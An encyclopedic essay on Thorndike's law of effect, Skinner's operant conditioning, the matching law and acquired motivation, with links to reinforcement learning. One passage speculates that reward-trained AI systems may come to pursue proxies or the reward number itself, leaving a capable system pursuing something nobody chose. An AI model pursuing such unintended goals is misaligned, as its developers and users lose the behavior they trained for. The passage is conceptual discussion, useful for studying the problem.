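# The law of effect, operant conditioning and the values that reward creates in learning machines

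## The law of effect and the question of learned values

The law of effect, a principle in the psychology of learning, holds that an animal becomes more likely to repeat an act that brought satisfaction in a given situation, and less likely to repeat one that brought discomfort. The American psychologist Edward Thorndike gave the law its classic wording in 1911, in a book that reprinted his earlier experiments on cats, dogs, chicks and monkeys. B. F. Skinner later built on the law to develop the study of operant conditioning, a form of learning in which the consequences of an act change how often it occurs. Computer scientists then took up the same idea in reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program tries actions and a numerical score changes which ones it later favors.

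Psychologists have long disagreed about whether rewards teach an animal only habits or also give it new wants. If rewards create wants, a person who once worked for food could come to care about money or praise. The same disagreement has returned with artificial neural networks that learn from reward, where it affects what we should expect these systems to pursue once nobody is scoring them.

### Thorndike's two laws

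*The History and Present Status of the Law of Effect* (Postman, 1947) traces the idea back before Thorndike, to the Victorian writers Herbert Spencer and Alexander Bain. In Spencer's version, an animal moves more or less at random until a movement happens to succeed. Pleasure follows, along with a surge of nervous energy that makes the movement easier to repeat. Thorndike added experiments and stated the idea precisely enough for others to challenge it.

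In *Animal Intelligence*, Thorndike (1911) states that when an animal responds to a situation in several ways, a response accompanied or closely followed by satisfaction will, "other things being equal", become more strongly connected to the situation. The animal is then more likely to repeat that response when the situation recurs. Discomfort likewise weakens the connection, and stronger satisfaction or discomfort changes it more. As Thorndike words it, the law describes a change in the bond between situation and response, and doesn't require the animal to remember the reward or expect another.

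Thorndike defined a satisfying state of affairs, or satisfier, by behavior, as one the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to attain and preserve, and an annoyer as one it commonly avoids and abandons. Typical satisfiers are food when hungry, company when lonesome and relief from pain. Satisfiers mostly help the species survive, but not always, since overeating and drunkenness also satisfy people. Thorndike thought that only observation could settle what satisfies a given animal. He also guessed that satisfaction strengthens connections because nerve cells maintain those that favor their own life processes. Postman called most such physiological explanations highly speculative.

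The phrase "other things being equal" covers several conditions. One is the delay between the response and its result. Thorndike imagined four boxes in which turning a button opens the door after one, five, fifty or five hundred seconds. A cat would learn to escape from the first box fastest and would almost certainly never learn to escape from the last. Attention also matters, since a cat that nudges the button with its nose while busy clawing somewhere else learns less from the success. Some responses also connect with a situation more readily than others, though Thorndike admitted that this condition was hard to illustrate.

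Thorndike also proposed a law of exercise, which holds that a response becomes more strongly connected with a situation the more often it has occurred there, and the more vigorous and prolonged it was, regardless of its result. A contemporary, Stevenson Smith, argued that repetition alone could explain learning, because an animal that tries responses until one succeeds will always end on the successful one. Thorndike offered a counterexample in which an animal has three responses, only one of which ends the trouble, and makes each response six times before trying another. Over many trials, the successful response will occur only a third as often as either of the failures. If repetition alone built habits, the animal would get worse at the problem with practice. Real animals get better, so the result of the act must contribute something to learning that repetition cannot. Thorndike later dropped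 the law of exercise, or at least, as Postman puts it, gave it a very minor place.

### Skinner's reinforcer

The weak point of the law of effect was the satisfier. If we know that a result satisfies a cat only because the cat acts to get it, then satisfaction can't explain why the cat acts that way. Postman repeats the critics' parody, in which the animal "does what it does because it does it", but doesn't think it's entirely fair. Still, Thorndike and his associates made no serious attempt to check their satisfiers outside the learning experiment. They assumed that the word "Right" or a little money would act as a satisfier.

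Skinner (1953), in *Science and Human Behavior*, defined a reinforcer only as a consequence that makes the behavior it follows more frequent. The definition leaves out any explanation of why the consequence has this effect. To test whether an event is a reinforcer, an experimenter counts how often an animal performs an act, arranges for the event to follow the act, and counts again. If the act has become more frequent, the event is a reinforcer for that animal under those conditions. Skinner saw nothing circular in classifying events by their effects, but he thought it would be circular to then say that the event strengthened the act *because* it was reinforcing.

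The definition covers both adding and removing something. Food is a positive reinforcer because adding it makes an act more frequent, and electric shock is a negative one because removing it does the same. Negative reinforcement is therefore not punishment, though people often confuse the two. Skinner also changed the unit of learning. A response that has already happened cannot change, so reinforcement makes a class of responses with the same result more frequent. He called this class an operant. When food follows every lift of a pigeon's head above a certain line, all the ways of getting the head above that line belong to one operant.

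Skinner's definition is clear, but it does not let anyone tell in advance what will reinforce a particular learner. Skinner granted that evolution probably explains why food, water and sex are reinforcing, but this explanation does not identify new reinforcers before they are tested. Asking people does not help much either, since they sometimes describe events that demonstrably reinforce them as unpleasant. A reinforcer in Skinner's sense need not be something the learner likes or wants.

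### Signals, tokens and money

Operant conditioning is one of two basic kinds of conditioning. The other is Pavlovian conditioning, named after the Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov, in which one event comes to signal another regardless of what the animal does. Pavlov sounded a tone and then put food in a dog's mouth, and after enough pairings the dog salivated at the tone alone. In operant conditioning, the food arrives only if the animal acts. Skinner (1935) drew a similar distinction in *Two Types of Conditioned Reflex and a Pseudo Type*. In his later account, Pavlovian learning gives an old response a new trigger, whereas operant learning can build skills such as walking, talking or driving a car.

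Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the standard textbook on the computational approach, match Pavlovian conditioning with prediction and operant conditioning with control. They offer this only as a first approximation, because a Pavlovian signal also prompts the animal to act, and most experiments probably involve both kinds of learning.

Food is a primary reinforcer, which means it works without any learning. A light does not reinforce a pigeon's behavior at first. But if food follows the light often enough and soon enough, the light becomes a conditioned reinforcer, and an experimenter can use it alone to train the bird to do something new. Skinner noted that the light loses this power quickly once the food stops.

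Some conditioned reinforcers have been paired with many primary ones, and these work almost regardless of what the learner lacks at the moment. Skinner called them generalized reinforcers and included attention, approval, affection and, above all, money. He doubted that people are born with a need for approval or a love of money, though they speak as if they were. Money is too recent an invention for a need for it to have evolved, and one can usually watch it become reinforcing to a child. Yet people can seem to value money entirely for its own sake, and Skinner wrote that a miser may starve rather than give it up.

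A light paired with food loses its value to a pigeon soon after the food stops, but a miser still wants money after it has stopped serving any of its original purposes. Anyone asking whether learned wants last has to explain this difference.

### Three claims in one law

People credit the law of effect with three claims that are easy to run together.

In its most modest form, the law of effect is that consequences change how often an act occurs. Skinner's test requires only this, and he insisted that the law was just a rule for changing behavior, "not a theory".

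Response strengthening is the hypothesis that a reinforcer directly strengthens the link between a situation and the response just made, as Thorndike's talk of bonds implies. This is a stronger claim than that consequences change how often a response occurs, and one can accept the change in frequency but reject this explanation of it. For example, a cat might claw at a loop because it has learned that clawing opens the door and it wants to get out. Edward Tolman and his colleagues argued that rewards and even shocks could work as signals, and Postman reports that they had strong experimental evidence. Some behaviorists have doubts too. Baum (2012), in *Rethinking Reinforcement*, calls the concept of reinforcement "at least incomplete and almost certainly incorrect", and would start instead from the way animals divide their behavior among alternatives.

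The remaining claim is that a history of reward creates new wants. Psychologists speak of acquired motivation, a want or an aversion that exists because of learning. Skinner's remarks on money and approval supply some of the most familiar examples, but he denied that wants or purposes explain anything. He thought that saying a man walks down the street in order to mail a letter was a short way of talking about what had followed such walks in the past. So the fact that an animal does something more often after being rewarded is not enough to show that it has a want. It would be better evidence if the animal learned some quite different act to get the same thing, or if it stopped working for a food that had been made disgusting to it somewhere else, a test known as outcome devaluation.

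Reward could strengthen an animal's responses without giving it any new wants. The animal would then act from habit, pressing a lever even for food it no longer wanted to eat. An animal could also acquire a new want without any strengthening of responses, if Pavlovian pairing made a token attractive and the animal then worked out how to get one.

### What psychology is said to have given up

Another claim usually listed among behaviorism's mistakes is that a science of behavior can ignore cognition. Thorndike held that the laws of effect and exercise explain all learning, including reasoning. On this account, a child learns to pick out anything red by making the same response to red apples, blocks, ribbons and balls until the response is firmly attached to redness and only loosely to everything else. Skinner went further, writing that when a man looks for his glasses, there is no current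 goal or purpose to take into account, only behavior that has led to finding glasses before.

The other is that any response can be conditioned as easily as any other, so inheritance hardly matters to what an animal can learn. Neither Thorndike nor Skinner put it that strongly. Thorndike included a proviso about readiness, and Skinner accepted that animals inherit the capacity for particular things to reinforce them. But Skinner also wrote that operant conditioning shapes behavior "as a sculptor shapes a lump of clay", which suggests that an animal has no inherited tendency to learn some responses more easily than others.

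If animals think and have strong inherited biases, some parts of the law of effect survive better than others. Consequences could still change how often such an animal does something, and the animal could certainly acquire new wants. The claim that reward strengthens responses is harder to defend, because an animal that knows what its acts lead to has a reason to repeat a rewarded act even without such strengthening.

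### From animals to programs

One of Sutton and Barto's examples, a robot that collects trash, illustrates the basic terms of reinforcement learning. The robot must decide whether to search another room or go back to its charger. The decision-maker is called the agent. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation, which Sutton and Barto liken to what psychologists would call a set of stimulus–response associations. The reward is a number that the training algorithm uses to adjust the policy. Suppose the reward is plus one for each piece of trash and minus ten for a dead battery. If searching with a low battery keeps leading to a reward of minus ten, the algorithm makes that choice less likely.

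A value function is a learned estimate of how much reward will follow from a situation or an action. Reaching the charger brings the robot no immediate reward, but it has high value because a charged robot will collect more trash. Value functions roughly like a conditioned reinforcer, a comparison Sutton and Barto also make. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes these weights, and because the same weights are used in many situations, a reward in one room can change what the robot does in another.

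Sutton and Barto, who drew heavily on the earlier researcher Harry Klopf, name the law of effect as one root of reinforcement learning, but they adopt only part of the tradition behind it. Some of their algorithms plan ahead with a model of the environment, which is close to what Skinner wanted to do without. They also deny that reinforcement learning implies a blank slate, and report that engineers have found it important to build in the kind of knowledge that evolution gives animals.

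Sutton and Barto write in their textbook that the agent's "sole objective" is to maximize its total reward over the long run. That describes the problem an engineer sets, but a network trained on that problem may end up pursuing something else. If every trash bin in the robot's building were blue, a robot that pursues trash, a robot that pursues blue objects and a robot that pursues the reward number could all behave alike and earn the same score. In a building with green bins, they might behave differently.

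Whether reward creates values matters to people who study AI because developers now use reward to train language models and other systems that act with some independence. If training leaves behind lasting tendencies to pursue particular things, or reinforcement-shaped values, then deciding what to reward, and in which circumstances, partly determines what the system will care about. A careless choice could produce a capable system that pursues something nobody chose. If training leaves only habits, the more likely problem is clumsy behavior in unfamiliar situations, which is less serious. Shard theory argues most directly that reward creates values. It proposes that reward builds many context-dependent motivations in a learner, each tied to what the learner was doing when rewarded. On that view, the trash robot might come to want to reach bins, and to want to reach the charger when its battery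 runs low, without caring about the reward number itself.

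## Laboratory experiments on rewarded responses

### Cats in puzzle boxes

Thorndike shut hungry cats in wooden boxes, put food outside, and timed how long each cat took to get out. Each box had its own mechanism. In one, the cat had to claw a loop at the front. In another, it had to press down a wooden bar that stuck out five inches into the box. The hardest boxes took three separate acts to open. The twelve cats ranged from about three to nineteen months old.

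Most of them went into a frenzy, clawing and biting at the bars for eight or ten minutes and paying little attention to the food. Sooner or later a paw caught the loop by accident and the door opened. Thorndike then put the cat back in. These are the times, in seconds, that cat 12 took to escape from the loop box on 24 successive trials:

| Trials | Escape times |
|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | 160, 30, 90, 60, 15, 28 |
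| 7 to 12 | 20, 30, 22, 11, 15, 20 |
| 13 to 18 | 12, 10, 14, 10, 8, 8 |
| 19 to 24 | 5, 10, 8, 6, 6, 7 |

The first five escapes took 71 seconds on average, and the last five took about 7. The cat improved unevenly, and its third escape took three times as long as its second. Thorndike attributed such reversals to luck, since early successes were largely accidents.

Thorndike took the gradual decline as evidence against insight. A cat that suddenly understood the loop should have escaped slowly until that moment and quickly ever after. Cat 12's times fell bit by bit, as they would if each success slightly strengthened the right movement and the useless ones gradually disappeared. Some cats mastered the simplest boxes almost at once, but Thorndike thought that a single success could fix a simple act without reasoning if the cat paid close attention to it. Only sudden mastery of a complicated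 box would have changed his mind, and his cats found those boxes the hardest. Five of the eight cats that tried the box with a thumb latch never learned to open it.

The design of the boxes weakens the argument, because it gave a cat little to reason about. In one box, stepping on a platform at the back raised a bolt at the top of the door. No animal could have worked that out by looking, so the experiment could not have revealed much insight even if cats had it.

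Success also taught the cats more than a single movement, changing their general way of dealing with boxes. After escaping from one box by clawing, a cat put into a different box clawed more and squeezed at holes less than it had at the start.

### Thorndike's second thoughts

Around 1930 Thorndike returned to the subject with new experiments, most of them on people. *After the Puzzle Boxes* (Hearst, 1999) describes how the results changed his mind. In one experiment, blindfolded volunteers tried hundreds of times to draw a four-inch line. Without feedback, the lengths they drew most often at first did not become more frequent, although the law of exercise predicts that they would. Once the experimenter told them how long each line was, they improved.

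Thorndike also compared reward with punishment. In one experiment, chicks chose among three alleys. One led to a large compartment with a minute of food and company, and the other two led to thirty seconds alone in a small compartment. The reward made chicks more likely to choose the same alley again, but confinement had little effect. Hearing "right" or "wrong" after each answer in a long list affected people in much the same way. Thorndike therefore withdrew the half of his law in which discomfort weakens a connection.

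The comparison was unfair. Half a minute alone was a mild punishment compared with the reward of food and company, and "wrong" gave less information than "right" because it ruled out one answer without identifying the correct one. Thorndike's son Robert, who ran many of the chick trials, recalled that chicks often refused to enter any alley just after a punishment, and that the scoring left those trials out and so missed this effect. Skinner at first agreed with Thorndike that punishment works only temporarily, then accepted that severe punishment can weaken behavior considerably.

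Other experiments bear more directly on response strengthening. Thorndike believed that reward acts on a connection automatically, whether or not the learner understands what is going on. He showed people two cards with lines of equal length, asked which card had the longer lines, and said "right" whenever they picked a card with a small inkblot. People who insisted they were judging only the lines still came to choose the card with the inkblot. Hearst cautions that it is hard to establish what these people had noticed, and that many researchers now doubt whether they learned without awareness.

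### Skinner's chamber and the schedules

Skinner wrote to Thorndike in 1939 that he had been "merely carrying on your puzzle box experiments", but he had changed what the experimenter measured. In Thorndike's box, a cat's escape ended the trial, and someone had to put the cat back. In Skinner's chamber, the animal stayed inside and could act again at once, so he could measure how often it acted. The foreword to the B. F. Skinner Foundation's reissue of *The Behavior of Organisms* (2016) describes the recorder he built for this. Each response moved a pen up one step on a moving chart, so a steeper line meant faster responding. The early subjects were rats, which pressed a lever for food pellets. Later subjects were often pigeons, which pecked a lit disc, or key, for a few seconds at a hopper of grain.

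A bird new to the chamber may never peck the key, and the experimenter cannot reinforce an act that does not occur. Skinner solved this problem with shaping by successive approximation. The experimenter first gives the bird food whenever it turns toward the key. Once the bird turns often, the experimenter gives food only for a step toward the key, then only when the bird's head comes near the key, and finally only for a peck. At each stage the bird's behavior varies, and the experimenter reinforces only the variants closest to a peck.

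Once the bird pecks reliably, food need not follow every peck. A schedule of reinforcement is the rule that determines which responses produce food. There are four basic ones:

| Schedule | Which response brings food | Typical pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ratio | The last of a set number | A pause after food, then a fast run |
| Variable ratio | The last of a number that varies around an average | Fast and steady |
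| Fixed interval | The first after a set time | A pause, then faster and faster responding |
| Variable interval | The first after a time that varies around an average | Moderate and steady |

In *Schedules of Reinforcement*, Ferster and Skinner (1957) kept birds on each schedule until performance was stable, but gave no objective test of stability.

Behavior on these schedules was hard to explain by the idea that reward simply stamps in whatever it follows. The Harvard psychologist Richard Herrnstein pointed to one example in *On the Law of Effect* (Herrnstein, 1970). Ferster and Skinner had moved two pigeons from a variable-interval schedule to a variable-ratio schedule that required the same number of pecks per reinforcer. One bird sped up and the other almost stopped. Stamping in doesn't explain either change, since a ratio schedule reinforces fast and slow pecking with equal probability.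 The birds weren't both just getting the most food they could either, because the one that slowed down got less.

Herrnstein explained both birds' behavior with a feedback loop. On a ratio schedule, faster pecking brings more food per minute, and more food strengthens pecking further. A bird that happens to slow down gets less food, which weakens its pecking further. On an interval schedule, pecking faster barely changes the amount of food, so the loop never starts.

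### Superstition in the pigeon

On all these schedules, food depends on what the animal does. In *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948), Skinner instead gave hungry pigeons five seconds at the food hopper at regular intervals, typically every 15 seconds, whatever they were doing. Six of the eight birds developed a distinct routine. One turned counterclockwise around the cage, another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner, and a third tossed its head as if lifting an invisible bar.

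Skinner proposed that each bird happened to be doing something when food first arrived, and that the food strengthened that act, making the bird more likely to be doing it at the next delivery. Timberlake and Lucas (1985) describe this account as a positive feedback loop. After Skinner switched off the food, one bird hopped from side to side more than 10,000 times before it nearly stopped. Skinner compared the birds to card players with rituals for changing their luck.

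If Skinner was right, a reinforcer can strengthen a response just by coming soon after it. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, repeated the procedure with closer observation. Four pigeons received food without having to do anything, either every 12 seconds or at varying intervals that averaged eight seconds. Simmelhag watched every session and pressed buttons to record 16 kinds of activity, so the two researchers could plot what each bird did in every second between feedings.

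After weeks of daily sessions, the birds' behavior fell into two groups. Soon after food, the birds performed what Staddon and Simmelhag called interim activities, such as turning in circles, flapping and pecking the floor. These varied from bird to bird and had usually stopped well before the next feeding, so food could hardly have strengthened them by accident. Later in the interval, the birds began a terminal response that continued until the food arrived. On the 12-second schedule, all four birds ended up with the same terminal response, pecking at the wall around the hopper.

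Accidental reinforcement should have led different birds to settle on different acts just before food came. Pecking is how pigeons eat, and a fixed feeding interval is also a Pavlovian arrangement, in which the passage of time signals food. One bird at first put its head into the hopper opening just before food came. After the schedule changed, it came to peck at that point instead, even though food had regularly followed the older response. Staddon and Simmelhag also found that the general pattern hardly changed when they required a peck on the key.

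They concluded that a theory of learning needs one part to explain why an animal initially does certain things in a situation, and another to explain how reinforcement then eliminates some of them, much as natural selection eliminates some variants in a population. Skinner was not persuaded, and wrote in *Upon Further Reflection* that accidental reinforcement offered "some of the best evidence of the power of operant conditioning".

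Baum reexamined Skinner's published chart of the hopping bird relearning its routine. No hop came just before the first delivery of food, and perhaps none before the second. The hopping followed the food, which suggests that the food triggered it. Four pigeons is a small sample, but Baum cites several later studies with the same result. Accidental strengthening is now a poor explanation for the persistence of Skinner's birds.

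### The matching law

Herrnstein had meanwhile made the law of effect quantitative. In *Relative and Absolute Strength of Response* (1961), Herrnstein gave three pigeons two keys, each with its own variable-interval schedule. The two schedules together offered 40 reinforcers an hour, but Herrnstein changed how they divided these between the keys. After a bird switched keys, no peck could produce food for 1.5 seconds. With this penalty in force, the share of pecks that a bird gave to one key matched the share of food it got there to within about 8 percent. As a formula, the matching law is:

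B₁ / (B₁ + B₂) = R₁ / (R₁ + R₂)

Here B₁ and B₂ are the rates of responding on the two keys, and R₁ and R₂ are the rates at which they yield reinforcers. In one of Herrnstein's conditions, the first key delivered food about every 2.25 minutes, or 26.7 times an hour, and the second about every 4.5 minutes, or 13.3 times an hour, so the first key supplied two-thirds of the food. A bird making 3,000 pecks an hour should make 2,000 of them on that key. If we double the second key's rate and leave the first key's unchanged, each key supplies half the food. A bird still making 3,000 pecks an hour should then peck the first key only 1,500 times, even though that key delivers food at the same rate as before.

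Herrnstein's birds made about 100 pecks for each reinforcer, so they could have divided their pecks in almost any way, and arithmetic did not guarantee the match. If every peck had produced food, each key's share of the pecks would have equaled its share of the food whatever the bird did. The match did depend on the penalty for switching keys. Without it, two birds that got about 66 percent of their food from one key made only 50 and 56 percent of their pecks on that key. Herrnstein suggested that food was then also reinforcing the act of switching.

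At first Herrnstein thought that each key controlled its own pecking independently, with the rate of pecking simply proportional to the rate of food. That did not fit experiments with only one key. By 1970 he had a different account, in which even a lone response competes with everything else the animal could do, such as preening or looking around. If the total amount of behavior is a constant k, and R₀ stands for the reinforcers that come from all those other activities, then the matching law gives:

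B = kR / (R + R₀)

Suppose k is 90 responses a minute, pecking earns 40 reinforcers an hour, and everything else earns the equivalent of 20. The bird should peck 90 × 40/(40 + 20), or 60 times a minute. If the value of other activities rises to 80, it should peck only 30 times a minute. The same reinforcement therefore supports more responding in a barren environment than in a rich one (McDowell, 1982).

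Thorndike's law of effect predicts whether a response will become stronger from what followed it alone, whereas Herrnstein's version also considers the rewards for alternative responses, so a response can weaken without ever being punished or losing its reward. Nevin and Grace (2000), in *Behavioral momentum and the Law of Effect*, report that many researchers accept the single-response equation as a modern version of Thorndike's law, although it fails at very high rates of reinforcement and in long sessions. The equation also describes only the behavior an animal settles into, which more than one learning rule would produce.

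### The charge of circularity

These equations assume that we already know what counts as a reinforcer. Critics had called the law of effect circular, and therefore empty, for making the same assumption. Meehl (1950) replied to Postman's version of this complaint in *On the Circularity of the Law of Effect*.

Meehl imagined a scientist from Mars who knows nothing of hunger or pleasure and watches a rat in a T-shaped maze. The rat eventually turns right almost every time. Turning right brings it nearer to a green wall, the North Pole and a cup of sunflower seeds. The Martian changes these one at a time and discovers that only the seeds matter, and only if the rat has not eaten recently. The Martian then finds that the seeds also strengthen lever pressing, chain pulling and marble rolling.

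The law has content because the seeds also work elsewhere. Meehl defined a reinforcer as a stimulus that strengthens at least one response the animal can learn. His Weak Law of Effect states that any such stimulus will strengthen *all* the responses the animal can learn, which could easily be false. So once we have seen seeds strengthen a response in the maze, we can use them to explain why a rat presses a lever, just as we can explain why a door keeps closing by pointing to a spring. Meehl also stated a Strong Law, that no learning occurs without a reinforcer, which he called a "rash inductive leap".

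The reply answers the charge that the law is empty, but it makes the law depend on how widely reinforcers work. Meehl admitted that it would probably be nearly impossible to teach a very hungry cat to carry fresh liver across a room and put it in a box for a food reward. He thought such failures were rare and could always be traced to a stronger response that interfered, in this case eating the liver. If failures turned out to be common, the Weak Law would predict much less.

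David Premack, another American psychologist, avoided this circularity by predicting what would act as a reinforcer before training began. He treated a reinforcer as an activity, such as eating, and proposed that access to a more probable activity will reinforce a less probable one. The experimenter first lets the animal do as it likes, records how much time it spends on each activity, and uses that record to predict which activities will reinforce which others. By this rule, a thirsty rat should run in order to drink, but a rat with plenty of water and no recent access to a running wheel should drink in order to run.

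Premack's rule answers the charge more directly than Meehl's because it lets researchers predict whether an untried event will act as a reinforcer. It is also hard to reconcile with the Weak Law, since running would reinforce drinking at some times and not at others, and would never reinforce a still more probable activity. William Timberlake and James Allison later refined the rule so that an activity's power to reinforce depends on how far the experimenter holds it below the level the animal would choose for itself. Baum objects that neither rule explains why a rat would rather eat than press levers, and thinks the answer has to come from evolution.

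### Strengthening or guidance

None of this shows that reinforcers work by strengthening responses, and Baum thinks they do not. A pizza that arrives while someone is watching television does not make that person more inclined to watch television. Baum proposes instead that events that matter for survival and reproduction, such as food, mates and injuries, induce behavior, meaning that their presence brings out activities related to them. When pressing a lever produces food, pressing becomes one of the activities related to food. Food then prompts more pressing because it signals that more food is available there for pressing.

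Two older experiments support this reading. In 1953 Bullock and Smith gave rats ten sessions in which 40 lever presses each produced a pellet, and then pressing produced nothing for an hour. Over the ten sessions the rats pressed less and less during the unrewarded hour, as if the absence of pellets had become a signal to stop. If the pellets had only been strengthening the response, one might expect the rats to press at least as much in later sessions as in earlier ones. In 1958 Reid trained rats and pigeons to respond for food, then withheld it until they stopped responding. A single free piece of food then set off a burst of responding, even though it had followed no response and so could not have strengthened one.

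In Baum's most striking example, squirrel monkeys first learned to press a lever to avoid electric shocks. Later, pressing produced the same shocks at the end of a fixed interval, and the monkeys kept pressing. On Baum's account, the earlier training had made pressing a shock-related activity, so each shock brought out more of it. This explains the pressing without calling the shock a reward, which would be strange.

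These results show that food and shock can act as signals, which the strengthening theory had largely overlooked, but they don't show that food and shock act only as signals. Reid's free pellet revived the trained response because of the earlier training, so training must have caused a lasting change in the animal. Baum says that the response has "become" food-related. This describes the change without explaining how it happens, and a defender of strengthening could claim to be describing the same change.

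Wasserman, Orr and Li (2026), in *Variability, stability, and the law of effect*, describe a different difficulty. They showed pigeons five buttons on a touchscreen. Each button vanished when pecked, so there were 120 possible orders, and every order earned food. According to the University of Iowa (2026), where the three did the work, six birds performed the task about 30,000 times over eight months. If reward strengthens whatever behavior it follows, a bird's most common order should earn the most food, become stronger still and eventually replace the rest. The birds did narrow the range of orders they used, but none settled on one, and their use of their favorite orders kept rising and falling.

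Wasserman considers such instability inconsistent with the law of effect. It counts against the simplest kind of stamping in but is compatible with matching, because when every order produces food, each order's share of the food automatically equals its share of the behavior. Wasserman and colleagues suggest that reward stabilizes behavior while a lasting tendency to explore keeps disturbing it, so their explanation still includes some strengthening by reward. Aaron Blaisdell, a psychologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, who was not involved in the research, told Scientific American that the results were not very surprising and that the mechanisms in the brain remain an open question.

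Nevin and Grace defend the idea of strength, but they measure it by how hard behavior is to disrupt rather than how fast an animal responds. They compare strength to steel rods in concrete, which make no visible difference to a wall until it bears a load. Similarly, reward might make behavior harder to disrupt without making it much more frequent. In their metaphor of momentum, the rate of responding corresponds to the speed of a moving body, and resistance to disruption corresponds to its mass.

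In one of Nevin's experiments, pigeons pecked a key under two alternating signals. They earned about 60 reinforcers an hour during one signal and about 20 during the other, but pecked only somewhat faster during the richer one. Nevin then disrupted the pecking by giving free food between signals. Pecking slowed during both signals, but always by a smaller proportion during the richer one. Pecking also slowed when he withheld food altogether, and it again persisted more during the signal that had brought more food.

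In a well-known finding that seems to contradict this, animals that were fed for only some of their responses often keep responding longer after the food stops than animals that were fed every time. Nevin and Grace answer that stopping the food is a bigger change for animals that were fed every time, and that the change itself disrupts responding.

The pigeon experiment is good evidence that a history of reward has a lasting effect that the current rate of responding does not reveal, but it is weaker evidence for Thorndike's bond. Nevin and Grace conclude that resistance to disruption depends mainly on how much food comes with the signal, while the link between the response and food mainly affects how fast the animal responds. The durable part of the learning therefore looks more Pavlovian than Thorndike's law would suggest. Nevin and Grace also find that animals prefer the signals under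 which their responding is hardest to disrupt, and they treat preference and resistance as two measures of the same thing. If they are right, training leaves the pigeon with a liking for the richer signal as well as a pecking habit that is harder to disrupt.

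## Experiments on acquired wants in animals and people

Many behaviorists thought that the process by which food makes a pigeon prefer one signal to another also explains why people want money, praise or a tidy house. Clark Hull, a Yale psychologist whose theory was most influential in the 1940s, started from bodily needs. In his theory, hunger or thirst produces a drive, a tension that sets the animal moving, and whatever reduces the drive reinforces the act that came just before. Juechems and Summerfield's *Where does value come from?* traces this idea to older models of homeostasis, the way a body keeps its temperature or water near a set level.

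On this theory, new wants come from pairing, and something that regularly precedes a conditioned reinforcer can itself become a conditioned reinforcer. Hull's colleague Neal Miller spent years testing a strict version of the theory, which the biographical entry *Miller, Neal Elgar* sets out. In this version, an event can reinforce a response only if it follows the response immediately and either soon leads to a reduction of the drive behind the response or is closely associated with that drive's later reduction. Every human want would then trace back, through a chain of pairings, to the relief of some bodily need.

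Skinner rejected drives as explanations but accepted that pairing a stimulus with a reward could make the stimulus reinforcing. *Applied behavior analysis and the zoo* recounts that he paired a click with food and found that the click then reinforced lever pressing even when no food came. Later theories treat such a click as a learned prediction of reward. But a rat that presses a lever for a click does not have much of a new want, especially if it soon stops. Better evidence would come from an animal that learned several acts to get the same thing and kept wanting it after the original reward had ended.

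### Fear as a learned drive

Miller's best-known experiment, published in 1948, used a box with a white compartment and a black one. The rats had no marked preference for either at first. Miller then gave 25 rats electric shocks through the floor of the white compartment, which they could escape by running through an open door into the black one. After some trials, they ran out even when there was no shock.

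The running could have been just a habit. So Miller left the shock off, shut the door, and set it to open when the rat turned a small wheel. Thirteen of the rats opened the door at least four times in the first eight trials, and they got steadily faster over 16 trials. When Miller disconnected the wheel and made a bar open the door instead, they stopped turning the wheel and learned to press the bar.

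Turning the wheel had never ended a shock, so relief from shock could not have strengthened it. Miller concluded that the white compartment now aroused fear, and that escape from that fear reinforced whatever the rat had just done. This is strong evidence for an acquired aversion, because the rats learned two different acts to get away from the same place. It is weaker evidence for a general law of learning, because nearly half the rats seldom opened the door in the early trials and Miller left them out of his learning curve.

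The fear outlasted the shock long enough for a rat to learn two new skills, and learned avoidance can last much longer. In 1953 Richard Solomon, Leon Kamin and Lyman Wynne reported that dogs trained to jump a barrier to avoid very strong shocks kept jumping for hundreds of trials after the shocks had stopped. A dog that always jumps in time never stays long enough to find out that the shocks have stopped, so its persistence doesn't necessarily mean that its fear has become independent of them.

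However, *Learning and Motivation*, a summary of Miller's research, says that efforts to turn hunger into a learned drive failed. In an experiment that Miller and Arlo Myers published in 1954, rats that had found food in a compartment while hungry later learned to press a bar to get into it when they were full. But control rats that had never found food there learned just as well, so both groups apparently pressed the bar because they liked to explore, not because of an acquired hunger.

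Hunger can still have a lasting effect on an animal's preferences. Juechems and Summerfield cite evidence that animals given a certain food while hungry later prefer it to other foods, even when tested on a full stomach. This acquired taste for a particular food is less than a new drive, but it does not depend on the animal's current hunger.

### Chimpanzees that worked for poker chips

Pairing can teach animals to seek things as well as to fear and avoid them. The standard evidence comes from Yale, where John Wolfe taught six young chimpanzees to put poker chips into a vending machine that delivered grapes. Wolfe published the work in 1936, and Natural History's *Payday for Primates* (1947) gives a lively account of it. The chimpanzees had shown little interest in white chips before they learned to use the machine, but afterwards they scrambled for the chips and stole them from one another.

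Wolfe then tested whether the chimpanzees would work for chips. They had previously lifted a weighted handle on another machine to get grapes, and Wolfe replaced the grapes with chips that they could spend later. They worked as readily as before. One of them, Moos, collected 185 chips in ten minutes by lifting an 18-pound handle, brushing each chip to the floor so that he could lift again. The chimpanzees did no work when the machine held brass slugs that they could not spend.

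The chimpanzees did not want chips without limit. If Moos had no chips at the start of a ten-minute session, he almost always lifted the handle at least 100 times. When Wolfe gave him 30 chips beforehand, he lifted it 13 times. Unlike a miser, Moos seems to have wanted chips for the grapes they bought, and he already had enough to buy plenty. The animals also differed in how they handled delay. Velt refused to work if he had to hold his chips for an hour, while Moos and Bimba kept earning chips that they couldn't spend until the next day.

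Wolfe later gave the colors different uses. A blue chip could be exchanged for two grapes, a red one for water, and a yellow one for a ride home on the experimenter's back. Thirsty chimpanzees chose red chips over the other colors. A female called Bula was buying grapes when the experimenter put a white rat on the floor. She edged around it, grabbed a yellow chip, put it in the slot by the door and jumped onto the experimenter's back. Pairing explains how yellow chips could have become attractive to her, but it explains less well why she wanted one at that moment. Her choice is easier to understand if she knew what the chip would get her.

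In 1937 John Cowles showed that chimpanzees would also learn new choices when rewarded with tokens that they could exchange for food only later. Brosnan and de Waal (2005) cite Wolfe and Cowles as evidence that chimpanzees respond to a token much as they do to the food they can get for it. Some writers went further and treated the poker chips as symbols. In *Cumulative Record*, Skinner recalls conditioning a rat to behave similarly, to show that the behavior could be explained without assuming higher mental processes. His experiment shows that an animal can use tokens without understanding symbols, but it doesn't show that Bula learned to use them the way the rat did.

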